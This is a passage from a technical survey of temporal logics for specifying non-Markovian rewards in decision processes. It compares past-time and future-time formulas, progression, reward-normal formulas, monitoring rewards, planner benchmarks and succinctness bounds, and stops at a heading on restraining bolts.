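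The hard version added rewards of 2 for a non-stop journey, 5 for keeping a passenger who needs supervision with their supervisor, and 10 for travelling in one direction only. The methods based on temporal variables and subformula labels quickly ran out of memory. The future-operator method was fastest, although its MDP was only slightly smaller than the one from regression. Even the future-operator method could solve only very small problems. Thiébaux and colleagues point out that at a planning competition in 2000, a planner for problems without rewards had optimally solved problems with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much slower computer.

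### Past-time goals in classical planning

In *classical planning*, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The goal can be a past-time formula, which must be true of the whole run when the plan ends. In 2023 De Giacomo and colleagues, with Luigi Bonassi, Alfonso Gerevini and Enrico Scala, published Plan4Past, a program that translates such problems into ordinary classical planning problems.

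The translation uses the temporal variables introduced in 1997. De Giacomo and colleagues say that nobody had fully formalized the idea, and they prove it correct. The translation adds no new actions, so a sequence of actions solves the translated problem exactly when it solves the original one. A formula of length L needs at most L of these variables, so the description grows only modestly.

This is consistent with the lower bound. A goal containing Yⁿ p still adds n variables with 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. But a classical planner searches forward from one starting state and stops at the first plan it finds, so it may reach only a few of those combinations.

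De Giacomo and colleagues compared Plan4Past with two programs for goals written with future operators. One, by Baier and McIlraith (2006), builds an automaton for the goal that can be exponentially large. The other, by Torres and Baier (2015), avoids the large automaton by adding actions to the plan that keep track of the goal. All three passed their translations to the same planner, LAMA, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each solved.

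| Problems | Number | Plan4Past | Baier and McIlraith | Torres and Baier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by Torres and Baier | 32 | 32 | 20 | 32 |
| New: rovers collecting data | 40 | 33 | 22 | 6 |
| New: stacking blocks | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| New: production orders | 30 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| New: elevator | 29 | 29 | 29 | 4 |
| Total | 152 | 122 | 80 | 48 |

On the older problems, Plan4Past solved no more than Torres and Baier's program but was 5 to 15 times faster on average. On the rover problems in that set, Plan4Past averaged 1.4 seconds and the other program averaged 21.1. The extra actions explain most of this gap, since they made up 94.3 per cent of the plans that Torres and Baier's program found.

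Plan4Past's main advantage over the automaton of Baier and McIlraith was faster translation. LAMA examined similar numbers of states with either program, and the average times on the elevator problems were almost the same, at 232 and 228 seconds. But Plan4Past translated 94.7 per cent of all problems within ten seconds, whereas the automaton program translated only 7 of the 21 new problems with blocks.

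The totals make Plan4Past look somewhat better than it is. Its designers wrote 120 of the 152 problems themselves, stating the goals in past-time logic and then translating them into future operators. They also left out one family of Torres and Baier's goals, with many nested "until" operators, because they found no easy past-time version. All these problems require only a plan that reaches the goal, whereas a planner for an NMRDP has to look for the policy with the highest expected return.

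The same variables work when actions have several possible outcomes, because the variables' next values don't depend on the outcome. One such setting is *fully observable non-deterministic* (FOND) planning, where the agent sees each outcome but can't predict it. De Giacomo and colleagues treated both classical and FOND planning in 2022. In a longer 2025 paper, they tested Plan4Past with classical and FOND planners and report that it performed better overall than the methods for future-operator goals in both settings.

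## Could the same rewards be written with future operators?

Most of these rewards can also be written with future operators. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiebaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2002) adds a symbol to a future-time logic to mark the moment at which the agent receives its reward. Brafman and colleagues used only ordinary future operators but evaluated each formula on the history so far, as if the run had just ended.

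### A symbol for the moment of reward

The logic of Thiebaux and colleagues is called $FLTL. It has propositions and their negations, "and", "or", the symbol $, which one reads as "the reward is received now", and two operators:

- X φ, "next φ": φ is true one step from now.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": φ is true at every step from now until ψ is true, or for ever if ψ never is.

G φ, "always φ", abbreviates φ U ⊥. A formula describes a whole infinite run, starting from step 0. Here are three of the coffee rewards in both styles:

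| Reward for | Past formula | $FLTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| The first delivery | d ∧ ¬Y O d | ¬d U (d ∧ $) |
| Every step from the first delivery on | O d | G(d → G $) |
| The first delivery after each request | d ∧ Y(¬d S c) | G(c → X(¬d U (d ∧ $))) |

The last $FLTL formula is true of a run if, after every request, the next delivery comes with a reward. It is also true if the robot never delivers, because U does not require ψ to become true. If U did require this, the formula would be false of every run in which the robot ignores a request, whatever rewards it received.

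Rewarding the robot at every step would make all three formulas true, so truth alone does not settle when the robot should earn something. Thiebaux and colleagues therefore hand out as few rewards as possible. Let B be a set of finite histories, and let $ mean "the history up to now is in B". For a given formula φ, some sets B make φ true of every possible run. The histories that earn the reward are those that belong to all of these sets:

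B_φ = ⋂ { B : φ is true of every run when $ stands for B }

For G(d → $), every such B contains all histories that end in a delivery. The smallest one contains only those histories, so the robot earns a reward at each delivery and at no other step. Thiebaux and colleagues call this a "stingy" semantics.

They know of no simple general method for translating between the two styles, and translating by hand is risky. For "p has been true since q was", they give G(q → ($ U ¬p)). Applied to ¬d S c, which is true while a request is outstanding, this becomes G(c → ($ U d)). When a request c and a delivery d happen at the same step, ¬d S c is true, but the $FLTL formula requires no reward because d ends the "until" at once. The formula G(c → ($ ∧ X($ U d))) matches the past formula.

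### Progression

To use such a formula, a program has to decide at each step whether a reward is due, without knowing what comes next. It does this by *progression*. The program keeps a formula that describes which rewards are still to come, and when a new state s arrives, it rewrites the formula into one for the next step:

- A proposition becomes ⊤ if it is in s, and ⊥ if not.
- X φ becomes φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)), where φ′ and ψ′ are the results of rewriting φ and ψ.
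- $ becomes ⊤ if the agent receives the reward at this step, and ⊥ if not.

The program first rewrites the formula assuming the agent receives no reward. If the result is ⊥ (a contradiction), the formula can only be true if the agent is rewarded now, so the program gives the reward and rewrites the formula again with $ set to ⊤.

The formula ¬p U (p ∧ $) rewards the first p. In a state without p, p ∧ $ becomes ⊥ and ¬p becomes ⊤, which leaves ⊥ ∨ (⊤ ∧ (¬p U (p ∧ $))). This simplifies to the original formula, so the agent gets no reward and the same formula applies in the next state. In a state with p, ¬p becomes ⊥, and assuming no reward makes p ∧ $ become ⊥ too, so the whole formula becomes ⊥. The agent therefore earns the reward. With $ as ⊤, the formula becomes ⊤ and stays ⊤, so the agent never earns this reward again.

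The next table does the same for the coffee formula on the seven-step history. Let g be ¬d U (d ∧ $), and let f be the whole formula, G(c → X g).

| Step | True at this step | Formula before | Rewritten without a reward | Reward | Formula after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | f | f | no | f |
| 1 | c | f | f ∧ g | no | f ∧ g |
| 2 | nothing | f ∧ g | f ∧ g | no | f ∧ g |
| 3 | d | f ∧ g | ⊥ | **yes** | f |
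| 4 | d | f | f | no | f |
| 5 | c | f | f ∧ g | no | f ∧ g |
| 6 | d | f ∧ g | ⊥ | **yes** | f |

The program only ever holds f or f ∧ g, which correspond to the states "idle" and "waiting" of the coffee robot's two-state machine, so progression produces that machine from the formula. An expanded state pairs an original state with the current formula. Regression works backwards from the reward. Progression moves in the same direction as the run, so a planner that searches forward can create each label when it first needs it.

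### Formulas that reward the wrong history

Future operators make it possible to write rewards that cannot be given correctly. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example X p → $, which calls for a reward now if p is true at the next step. Progression first assumes no reward and gets ¬p, which is not a contradiction, so the agent receives nothing. If p then turns out to be true, ¬p becomes ⊥, but the reward was due a step earlier. Under the definition of B_φ, however, the agent should earn a reward at step 0 whatever happens next, because any first state might precede a state with p, and so every suitable B contains all histories of length one. Thiébaux and colleagues call such formulas *reward-unstable*, because whether a history must earn the reward depends on what follows it.

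Other formulas leave open which behaviour to reward. G(p → $) ∨ G(¬p → $) is true if the agent earns a reward whenever p is true, and also if it earns one whenever p is false. These two cases reward sets of histories with nothing in common, so B_φ is empty, yet giving no rewards makes the formula false. Thiébaux and colleagues call such formulas *reward-indeterminate*. Suppose that p means "the room is tidy" and that the room is tidy at step 0. Without a reward, the left half of the formula becomes ⊥ and the right half stays as it is. The program therefore gives no reward, keeps G(¬p → $), and from then on rewards the agent whenever the room is untidy. If the room is untidy at step 0, the program rewards tidiness instead.

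A *reward-normal* formula is both stable and determinate. Formally, for every run and every set B, the formula is true of the run exactly when B contains all the initial parts of the run that belong to B_φ. The formula therefore constrains only the rewards, and in only one way. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that progression rewards the right histories if the formula is reward-normal and never becomes ⊥ during progression.

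If a formula turns into ⊥, their program stops with an exception and shows the designer the sequence of states that caused it. This check catches X p → $ as soon as a run contains p at step 1, but it misses the tidy-room formula, which never becomes ⊥. It can also reject a harmless formula. X X ⊤ → $ means $, since there is always a step after next, but a program that doesn't simplify X X ⊤ will withhold the reward and reach a contradiction two steps later. The program could avoid some of these failures by revising earlier decisions, but Thiébaux and colleagues ruled this out for speed.

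A program can also check in advance whether a formula belongs to a class that does express behaviours, according to a 2005 result that Slaney summarizes in *Selected papers on Temporal Logic*. This check is at least as hard as deciding whether a $FLTL formula is true of all runs, so for routine use Thiébaux and colleagues recommend common-sense precautions, such as not making a reward depend on a statement about the future.

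### Judging a future formula on the history so far

The other approach needs no special symbol. It uses LTLf, linear temporal logic on finite traces. Let the history be ⟨s₀, …, sₙ⟩. Propositions, "not" and "and" work as usual, and the temporal operators have these conditions at step i:

- X φ is true at step i if i < n and φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ is true at every step from i up to j − 1.

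This U requires ψ to become true, unlike the U of $FLTL. F φ ("eventually φ") is defined as ⊤ U φ, and G φ as ¬F¬φ. A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0.

At the last step there is no next step, so X φ and X ¬φ are both false there. This mirrors the behaviour of Y at step 0. The formula ¬X ⊤ is true only at the last step and has the abbreviation "last". It lets a designer refer to the present. The reward for a requested cup of coffee becomes

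F(c ∧ X(¬d U (d ∧ last)))

which is true of a history if someone made a request at some step, and the first delivery after that step is happening now. Without "last", the formula would stay true for ever after the first requested cup.

Brafman and colleagues write their rewards in LDLf, linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi introduced in 2013. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) is an earlier statement of the same proposal. LDLf combines LTLf with regular expressions, which describe patterns of steps. In a pattern ρ, a semicolon means "followed by", + means "or", and an asterisk means "any number of times, including none". A pattern can also include a test, written φ?, which checks a formula without moving on a step. There are two ways to use a pattern:

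- ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of steps from here matches ρ and φ is true where it ends.
- [ρ]φ is true if φ is true at the end of every such stretch.

If "end" marks the point after the last step, the coffee reward can be written as ⟨true*; c; (¬d)*; d⟩end. This is true if the whole history consists of any number of steps, then a request, then any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery. Patterns can also involve counting. For example, ⟨(p; p)*⟩end is true if p has held at every step and the number of steps is even, a condition that no PLTL formula can express.

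Brafman and colleagues give LDLf versions of the rewards from the older papers. Their formula for rewarding the first response to a request has ¬d; (¬d)* where the formula above has (¬d)*, so it requires at least one step without a delivery. On the seven-step history, it rewards the cup at step 3 but not the one at step 6, which the robot delivered straight after the request. Their formula for rewarding a goal at most once every k steps is ⟨(¬g)*; g; ((¬g)ᵏ; (¬g)*; g)*⟩end. It must match the whole history, so if the agent ever achieves g twice with fewer than k steps in between, it can never earn the reward again.

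Patterns work best when the designer has a procedure in mind. In an example from Brafman and colleagues, a physician should check a patient (a), then update the patient's record (b), repeat this, and occasionally upload the records to a server (c). In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)*; c)*⟩end, while their LTLf version needs five separate conditions. But the asterisk allows zero repetitions, so a physician who only uploads also satisfies the LDLf formula and would earn the reward at every step. The pattern ((a; b); (a; b)*; c)* requires at least one patient before each upload.

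### When to give the reward

An LTLf formula that is true of a history can become false when the history is extended, so the designer has to choose when to evaluate it. The standard example, G(c → F d) ("every request eventually gets coffee"), is true at steps 0, 3, 4 and 6 of the seven-step history and false at steps 1, 2 and 5. The table gives the rewards under four evaluation schedules.

| When the agent is rewarded | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
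|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step where the formula is true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Once, when the run ends after step 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At every step, 1 if true and −1 if false | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Only on a change, 1 if it becomes true and −1 if it becomes false | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Brafman and colleagues use the first schedule by default, as Bacchus and colleagues did before them. This schedule has the faults of persistent rewards because F d is the same as O d.

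For the second schedule, Brafman and colleagues add an action "stop" and a proposition "done", which stop makes true and after which no action is possible. The agent then earns a formula's reward at most once, based on its whole run, and gets no credit if the formula was true only for a while. But if the agent can choose when to stop, it can satisfy G(c → F d) by stopping before anyone makes a request. They convert each formula φ into done ∧ φ. If φ is a future formula, the conversion is always false because it requires "done" to be true at step 0, so the designer needs F done ∧ φ instead. With a past formula φ, done ∧ φ would be correct as written.

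The third schedule is a simple case of the *monitoring rewards* in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020). They distinguish four verdicts on a formula. It is *temporarily true* if the history satisfies it but some continuation would not, and *permanently true* if the history and every continuation satisfy it. *Temporarily false* and *permanently false* are defined in the same way. A monitoring reward is a list ⟨φ, r, c, s, f⟩, where φ is the formula and the numbers are r for temporarily true, c for temporarily false, s for permanently true and f for permanently false.

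For example, take ⟨G ¬p ∨ F q, 1, −1, 10, 0⟩. The agent earns 1 per step while neither p nor q has occurred. Once p has occurred without q, it loses 1 per step. From the first q on, it earns 10 per step. The agent receives the number for the current verdict at every step, not only when the verdict changes, so a permanent verdict gives the same number until the run ends.

The verdicts need no extra memory, because a program can compute them from the DFA for φ by checking which states are reachable from the current one. For instance, the formula is permanently true if the current state and all states reachable from it are accepting. In an episode of fixed length, a permanent verdict also determines all the remaining rewards from that formula, so the program can give a learning agent the total early.

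De Giacomo and colleagues use monitoring rewards to rewrite the reward functions of several standard test problems. For Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach a goal position as fast as possible, ⟨F goal, 0, −1, 0, 0⟩ subtracts 1 at every step until the car arrives. Their version of a problem in which a taxi has to deliver a passenger includes ⟨F bad, −10, 0, 0, 0⟩ as a penalty for illegal actions. This penalty never applies, because F bad is temporarily false before the first illegal action and permanently true afterwards, and the reward for both verdicts is 0. Moving the −10 to the place for "permanently true" would penalize the taxi at every step from the first illegal action on. The correct version is ⟨F(bad ∧ last), −10, 0, 0, 0⟩, which penalizes the taxi once for each illegal action. In past-time logic, the same penalty is the pair (bad : −10).

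A designer who wants the fourth schedule can use a reward machine or two past formulas. If w stands for ¬d S (c ∧ ¬d), meaning "someone is waiting", the formulas and their rewards are (Y w ∧ ¬w : 1) and (w ∧ ¬Y w : −1).

### Which style suits rewards better?

Bacchus and colleagues chose past operators because a PLTL formula can't make a reward depend on later steps. Thiébaux and colleagues acknowledge that in $FLTL the designer is responsible for avoiding such dependence, and the best they can offer is the exception or a restricted set of formulas. LTLf and LDLf, as Brafman and colleagues use them, also avoid the problem because each formula is judged only on the history so far. However, the operators lose their usual meaning. "Eventually" now means "by now", and a formula that seems to describe the whole run describes only the history so far, so whether it is true can change at the next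 step.

Thiébaux and colleagues think that the more natural style depends on the case. Letting children have a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day fits a past formula, while promising them a movie if they tidy their room fits a future one. This is a fair point about wording, but both rewards can be written in either style, and a planner only needs the steps at which the reward is due. Thiébaux and colleagues also hope that $FLTL could one day describe uncertain promises, such as a dessert or a movie at some time next week. Brafman and colleagues go further and call their own language "likely to be more intuitive" because, they argue, people who verify programs mostly use future operators. Neither group tested its view on people who write rewards.

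The published formulas offer some indirect evidence for each side. Future formulas are easier for sequences, because they list events in the order they happen. For three goals in a row, the future version is F(g₁ ∧ X F(g₂ ∧ X F(g₃ ∧ last))), while the past version, g₃ ∧ Y O(g₂ ∧ Y O g₁), starts from the last goal. Past formulas cause trouble at step 0, as in the 1997 treatment of H, while future formulas cause trouble at the end of the history, as with "done" and the taxi's fine. A run has only one step 0, but under the default schedule every step is the end of the history that the program evaluates. This favours past formulas for rewards that concern an event happening now.

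Thiébaux and colleagues preferred future operators for a computational reason. Their planners build the expanded MDP piece by piece and may have to stop at any time, so they cannot spend long on preparation. This rules out regression's slow search for small labels, and labels made from all subformulas would be too numerous. Progression needs no such search, yet it produces only k + 1 labels for a deadline of k steps. It can also prune the planner's search. If the designer knows that good plans always follow p with q, the planner can progress G(p → X q) alongside the rewards and abandon a run as soon as the formula becomes ⊥.

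This advantage is smaller now. Brafman and colleagues suggest building the automaton for each reward formula in advance and making it as small as possible, which is usually cheap because formulas are much smaller than the MDP. The planner can then follow the automaton forward and create only the expanded states it reaches. A past formula has such an automaton too, as De Giacomo and colleagues note in their paper on monitoring rewards. A minimal automaton merges two histories exactly when every continuation would earn the same reward after both, so for a single formula the result is as small as progression could make it. (In the worst case, the automaton for a future formula can be much larger than the one for a past formula of the same length.)

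Future operators still have better software. According to Spot's *Using ppLTLTT to work with pure-past LTL subformulas*, the Spot toolkit, which turns temporal logic into automata, does not support past operators. It refers users to a separate program, ppLTLTT, which turns past formulas into DFAs. Designers who start with future operators may be able to switch later, because programs can translate some future formulas into past ones. *An optimal pastification algorithm for LTL[X, F] and LTL[X,G]* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2026) presents such an algorithm for formulas built with "next" and "eventually", although its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

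## What can past-time formulas express, and how compactly?

PLTL formulas can express exactly the *star-free* sets of histories. Thiébaux and colleagues credit this result to Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck ("The Glory of the Past", 1985).

The term comes from regular expressions, the patterns that LDLf uses. A regular expression combines single steps with "or", "followed by" and an asterisk (the star) for repetition. A star-free expression has no asterisk but may use "not", which matches every stretch of steps that a given pattern doesn't match. Let "any" be the pattern that matches everything. The coffee reward is then

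any; c; not(any; d; any); d

This means any stretch of steps, then a request, a stretch without a delivery, and a delivery. The LDLf version had (¬d)* where this one has "not(any; d; any)", so some asterisks are easy to remove. Even (a; b)* is star-free if every step is either a or b but never both, because it describes histories that start with a, end with b and never have the same letter twice in a row. (The empty history also matches, but no run is empty.) But no star-free expression describes (p; p)*, which matches when p has held at every step and the number of steps is even.

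### Why PLTL cannot count

If a process stays in the same state forever, every PLTL formula settles on one truth value, and a formula with at most k nested Ys settles by step k. Propositions never change in such a run. Y φ repeats the values of φ one step later, so it settles at most one step after φ. φ S ψ settles as soon as both φ and ψ have: it is true if ψ is true, false if both are false, and keeps its previous value if only φ is true. O and H can be defined from S.

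No PLTL formula is true at exactly the even steps, or at exactly the steps 0, k + 1, 2(k + 1) and so on. PLTL therefore cannot reward a permanently tidy room once every k + 1 steps.

Gretton (2014), in *A More Expressive Behavioral Logic for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, proves a more general version, which the 1985 paper had stated without proof. Every PLTL formula describes a *noncounting* set of histories, meaning that there is a number n such that repeating any stretch of steps n + 1 times instead of n never changes whether a history is in the set, whatever comes before and after the stretch. For the coffee formula, n = 2 is enough. For (p; p)* no n works, because adding one more p always changes whether the history is in the set.

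Some conditions can't be checked by any finite-state machine. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of rewarding a robot for taking equal numbers of steps left and right. If the robot takes n steps left and then n steps right, the machine has to record n when the robot turns round, and finitely many states can't distinguish infinitely many values of n. Regular expressions and reward machines therefore can't express this condition either. In a corridor with ten squares, though, n is at most 9, so the designer can list the cases.

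### Restoring the ability to count

LDLf can count because it allows the asterisk on any pattern. One change to a formula from Brafman and colleagues gives the reward that PLTL could not express, for d when the agent has earned nothing in the previous k steps. For k = 2 it is

⟨(¬d)*; d; (true; true; (¬d)*; d)*⟩end

The new formula has "true" where the original has ¬d, so after each rewarded delivery, two steps of any kind must pass before another delivery counts. It is true at steps 3 and 6 of the seven-step history. If d holds at every step, it is true at steps 0, 3, 6 and so on.

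Past operators can do the same in *pure-past LDL*, which *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues, 2020) describes alongside PLTL. In this logic, the formula ⟪ρ⟫φ is true if one can go back from the present, through steps that match the pattern ρ, to a point where φ is true. The condition that p holds at every step and the number of steps is even becomes ⟪(p; p)*⟫start, where "start" marks the point before step 0.

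The definition in their paper lets a pattern go back to step 0 but not past it, so no formula can depend on what was true at step 0. This error can be fixed by letting patterns go to one point before step 0, just as LDLf patterns can go to one point beyond the last step.

With an added clock, the designer can stay in PLTL. If z is true at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, H p ∧ z is true exactly when p has always held and the number of steps is even. But a clock's values are fixed in advance, while the reward for d with k = 2 depends on when the agent last earned a reward. An agent that achieves d at every step earns a reward every three steps, and one that achieves it at every other step earns a reward every four. A clock with a period of three works only for the first agent. A more flexible extension counts the steps at which a chosen formula was true and tests the remainder after division by a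 fixed number. According to *LTL can be more succinct*, LTL with this addition expresses the same conditions on finite histories as first-order logic with the same kind of counting.

Counting does not make reasoning about formulas harder in the worst case. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows that deciding whether some history satisfies a formula is PSPACE-complete for both LTLf and LDLf. This means the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and is as hard as any other problem that can be solved with polynomial memory.

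### Past and future formulas describe the same histories

PLTL and LTLf can describe exactly the same sets of finite histories. De Giacomo and colleagues prove this in their 2020 paper using *first-order logic*, which describes steps with "there is", "for all" and "earlier than". In this logic, the coffee condition is that d is true now, there is an earlier step x where c is true, and d is false at all steps between x and now. Every PLTL or LTLf formula translates directly into first-order logic. To translate in the other direction, they use a 1980 theorem that turns any first-order statement about a finite history into LTLf.

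To get a PLTL formula instead, they exchange "earlier" and "later" in the statement, translate the result into LTLf, and replace every X with Y and every U with S. This replacement, which they call a *swap*, keeps the length of the formula but reverses the histories it describes, so a swap alone changes the meaning. In their example, a formula for a robot that is in a decontaminated room and obtained a permit earlier becomes one for a robot that is in the room and will obtain the permit later.

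The same relationship holds between pure-past LDL and LDLf. Both can describe every set of histories that a regular expression can.

PLTL and LTLf have equal expressive power, but some rules are easier to write in one than in the other. The rule that a passenger pays a new fare before each bus ride is H(b → Y(¬b S f)) in PLTL. The LTLf version in the 2020 paper has one part for the time before the first fare and another for the time after each ride, and both are wrong. The first part lacks a negation, so it requires the passenger to board a bus at step 0. The second uses X, which is always false at the last step. The formula is therefore false of any history that ends with a ride unless the passenger paid in that same step, and a reward attached to it would be lost at almost every legal ride.

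### What became of the question about $FLTL

In 2006, Thiébaux and colleagues left open whether $FLTL, their logic with a symbol for the moment of reward, describes the same sets of histories as PLTL.

Gretton proved that the formulas in a restricted grammar of $FLTL, designed to exclude the badly behaved ones, describe only noncounting regular sets. These are the star-free sets, so PLTL can express all of them.

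This extends to all reward-normal formulas. Suppose the agent receives the reward at every step of a run except step n. By definition, a reward-normal formula is then false exactly if the history up to step n should have earned the reward. Here $ means "any step but n", which first-order logic can express. What follows step n makes no difference, so we can assume that the run continues in some fixed way. The rewarded histories are therefore definable in first-order logic, and so in PLTL.

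Gretton's grammar cannot express some PLTL rewards, such as the one for H(x → Y z), which the agent earns as long as every x so far came one step after z. Formulas in the grammar describe finite combinations of patterns in which an asterisk can repeat only a single step. If such a pattern matches a long enough run of alternating z and x, it also matches a run with two x's in a row, which should not earn the reward. Full $FLTL can express this reward, with x ∨ ($ ∧ (X $ U (¬z ∧ X x))). Gretton does not address whether full $FLTL can express every PLTL reward.

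Gretton's proposal, $*FLTL, has several numbered $ symbols, which formulas may negate. One reward can depend on an earlier one, so the logic can express counting. He mentions traffic lights, which stay red and then green for fixed numbers of steps. Rewriting formulas step by step has the same time complexity as in $FLTL.

### How large the automaton can get

Past and future formulas do differ in the size of their DFAs. For a PLTL formula with L symbols, a DFA can use as its states the labels that record which subformulas are true, because each label and the next state of the original decision process determine the next label. This DFA has at most 2ᴸ states plus an initial state.

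A future formula is evaluated at step 0, but the truth of its subformulas there can depend on steps that haven't happened yet. A program that reads the history forwards therefore records, for each combination of truth values the subformulas might have at the next step, whether the whole formula would then be true. There are up to 2ᴸ combinations, and so up to 2^(2ᴸ) different records. For L = 5, the limit is over four billion records, compared with 32 combinations for a past formula.

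De Giacomo and colleagues derive these bounds from a 1981 theorem about *alternating automata*, which can follow several continuations at once and combine the results with "and" and "or". An equivalent DFA may need doubly exponentially many states, but one that reads the input in reverse needs only exponentially many. Since a past formula is a future formula read in reverse, its DFA needs only exponentially many states.

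| Language | Can it count? | Largest DFA, as the formula grows |
|---|---|---|
| PLTL | No | Exponential |
| LTLf | No | Doubly exponential |
| Pure-past LDL | Yes | Exponential |
| LDLf | Yes | Doubly exponential |

The same gap appears in the time needed to solve an NMRDP. According to the 2020 paper, this time grows at most exponentially with the length of the reward formulas in the two past logics, but can grow doubly exponentially in LTLf and LDLf. The same difference appears in FOND planning.

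The advantage of past-time formulas disappears in classical planning. There, the planner controls everything that happens, so it can use a *nondeterministic* automaton, which may guess what comes next and accepts if some sequence of guesses succeeds. Such an automaton is at most exponentially large, even for a future formula. The planner can't rely on guesses when outcomes are partly random.

### Conditions that are short in only one direction

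These bounds compare formulas of equal length, but a condition may need a much longer formula in one logic than in the other. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023) show that this happens in both directions, giving a family of conditions for each, in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*.

Suppose that there are m propositions, so that there are N = 2ᵐ possible states, and that any state can follow any other. Consider two conditions:

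- *Return*: the agent has been back in its starting state at some point.
- *Revisit*: the agent has been in its present state before.

A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it whenever "revisit" is false. Return has a short PLTL formula and revisit a short LTLf formula, where ⋀ means that the part after it holds for every proposition pᵢ:

- Return: O(Y ⊤ ∧ ⋀ (pᵢ ↔ Y O(start ∧ pᵢ)))
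- Revisit: F(X ⊤ ∧ ⋀ (pᵢ ↔ X F(last ∧ pᵢ)))

In these formulas, "start" is true only at step 0 and "last" only at the last step. The PLTL formula is true if, at some step after step 0, every proposition had the value it had at step 0. The LTLf formula is its mirror image, and both grow in proportion to m. The published formulas omit Y ⊤ and X ⊤, so they are true in some cases where they should be false. For example, the published formula for return is true of every history that begins with all propositions false.

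PLTL has no short formula for a revisit, where the current state also occurred at an earlier step. Y O can reach any earlier step, but no operator then returns to the present to compare the two states. A designer can instead list every state, as in (s₁ ∧ Y O s₁) ∨ (s₂ ∧ Y O s₂) ∨ …, with one disjunct for each of the N states.

No PLTL formula can be much shorter, because the reward depends on the whole set of states the agent has visited. If two histories end in the same state but have visited different sets, some next state earns the reward for one but not the other. Each original state therefore needs 2ᴺ labels. A PLTL formula with L symbols produces at most 2ᴸ labels, so L is at least N. With 20 propositions, the PLTL formula needs more than a million symbols, while the LTLf formula needs a few hundred. The same bound applies to return in LTLf, because replacing the future operators in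 a short LTLf formula for return with past operators would give an equally short PLTL formula for revisit.

Artale and colleagues reach the same conclusions by a different route, and their theorems hold despite an error in the argument. They claim that any nondeterministic automaton for "two steps of the history are alike" has doubly exponentially many states. In fact N + 2 states are enough, because the automaton can guess the earlier of the two steps, store its state and wait for that state to recur. The claim is true of the opposite condition, that no two steps are alike. The theorems still follow because adding "not" to a formula for one condition gives a formula for the other.

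The number of labels depends on the condition and not on the logic:

| Propositions | Possible states N | Labels for return (N + 1) | Labels for revisit (2ᴺ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | about 4.3 billion |

Return needs few labels because the agent only has to remember its starting state until it gets back there. The LTLf formula for revisit is short, but the expanded MDP is still enormous. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024), in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*, make a similar point about building a system that is guaranteed to satisfy a formula. For conditions like revisit, the worst-case time is doubly exponential in either logic. For conditions like return, it is exponential if the designer uses PLTL, and triply exponential if the designer first writes the longer LTLf formula.

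The 2024 paper also gives a more everyday example. Suppose that from some point on, each of n visitors has an escort until they sign out. A future formula can use a separate "until" for each visitor and join them with "and", so its length grows in proportion to n. The only past formula Artale and colleagues know lists every order in which the visitors might sign out. Five visitors have 120 possible orders, and ten have over 3.6 million. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no past formula is substantially shorter.

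### What translation costs

A program that translates between the two logics cannot avoid these long formulas. The best general method in the 2020 paper turns an LTLf formula into a DFA, which may be doubly exponentially larger, and then turns the DFA into a PLTL formula, which may be exponentially larger than the DFA. The result is at most triply exponential in size, and the same bound holds for translating PLTL into LTLf. Going through first-order logic would be worse, because no fixed number of exponentials bounds the length of the result. For translations between pure-past LDL and LDLf, the bound is doubly exponential.

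The examples of return and revisit show that translating between PLTL and LTLf, in either direction, can increase formula size at least exponentially. The best known upper bound given in the 2024 paper is triply exponential, so the worst-case increase lies somewhere between the two.

Even without the binary operators "until" and "since", translating a future formula into a past one can make it exponentially longer. *Succinctness of Cosafety Fragments of LTL via Combinatorial Proof Systems (extended version)* (2024) proves this for conditions of the kind "something good eventually happens", where some future formulas of length proportional to n have past versions of length exponential in n. The result also shows that a translation algorithm from another 2023 paper by Artale and colleagues is optimal, because no algorithm can avoid exponentially long past formulas in the worst case.

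### Choosing a reward language

PLTL can express rewards for first achievements, responses to requests, deadlines and sequences, all of which are star-free. Rewarding every third delivery is not star-free, but pure-past LDL, LDLf and reward machines can express it. A reward machine is often the simplest choice for counting, and it needs only three states for this reward.

A designer choosing between PLTL and LTLf should use the logic that expresses the condition briefly and naturally, and not translate it into PLTL afterwards for the smaller worst case, as De Giacomo and colleagues also advise. One advantage of PLTL is that the length of the formula limits the number of labels in advance. A 12-symbol PLTL formula produces at most 4,096 labels per original state, while an LTLf formula of that length has no useful limit. For many ordinary rewards, including the coffee reward, both logics lead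 to the same small automaton.

If a reward condition needs too many labels, the designer has to change the condition, because changing the logic doesn't help. For example, rewarding a robot for every state it has not visited before requires a record of all visited states. Rewarding it only for the first visit to each of five rooms requires five bits, or 32 labels, and PLTL expresses each reward with a short formula such as g ∧ ¬Y O g.

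## How does a restraining bolt impose temporal rules on a learning agent?

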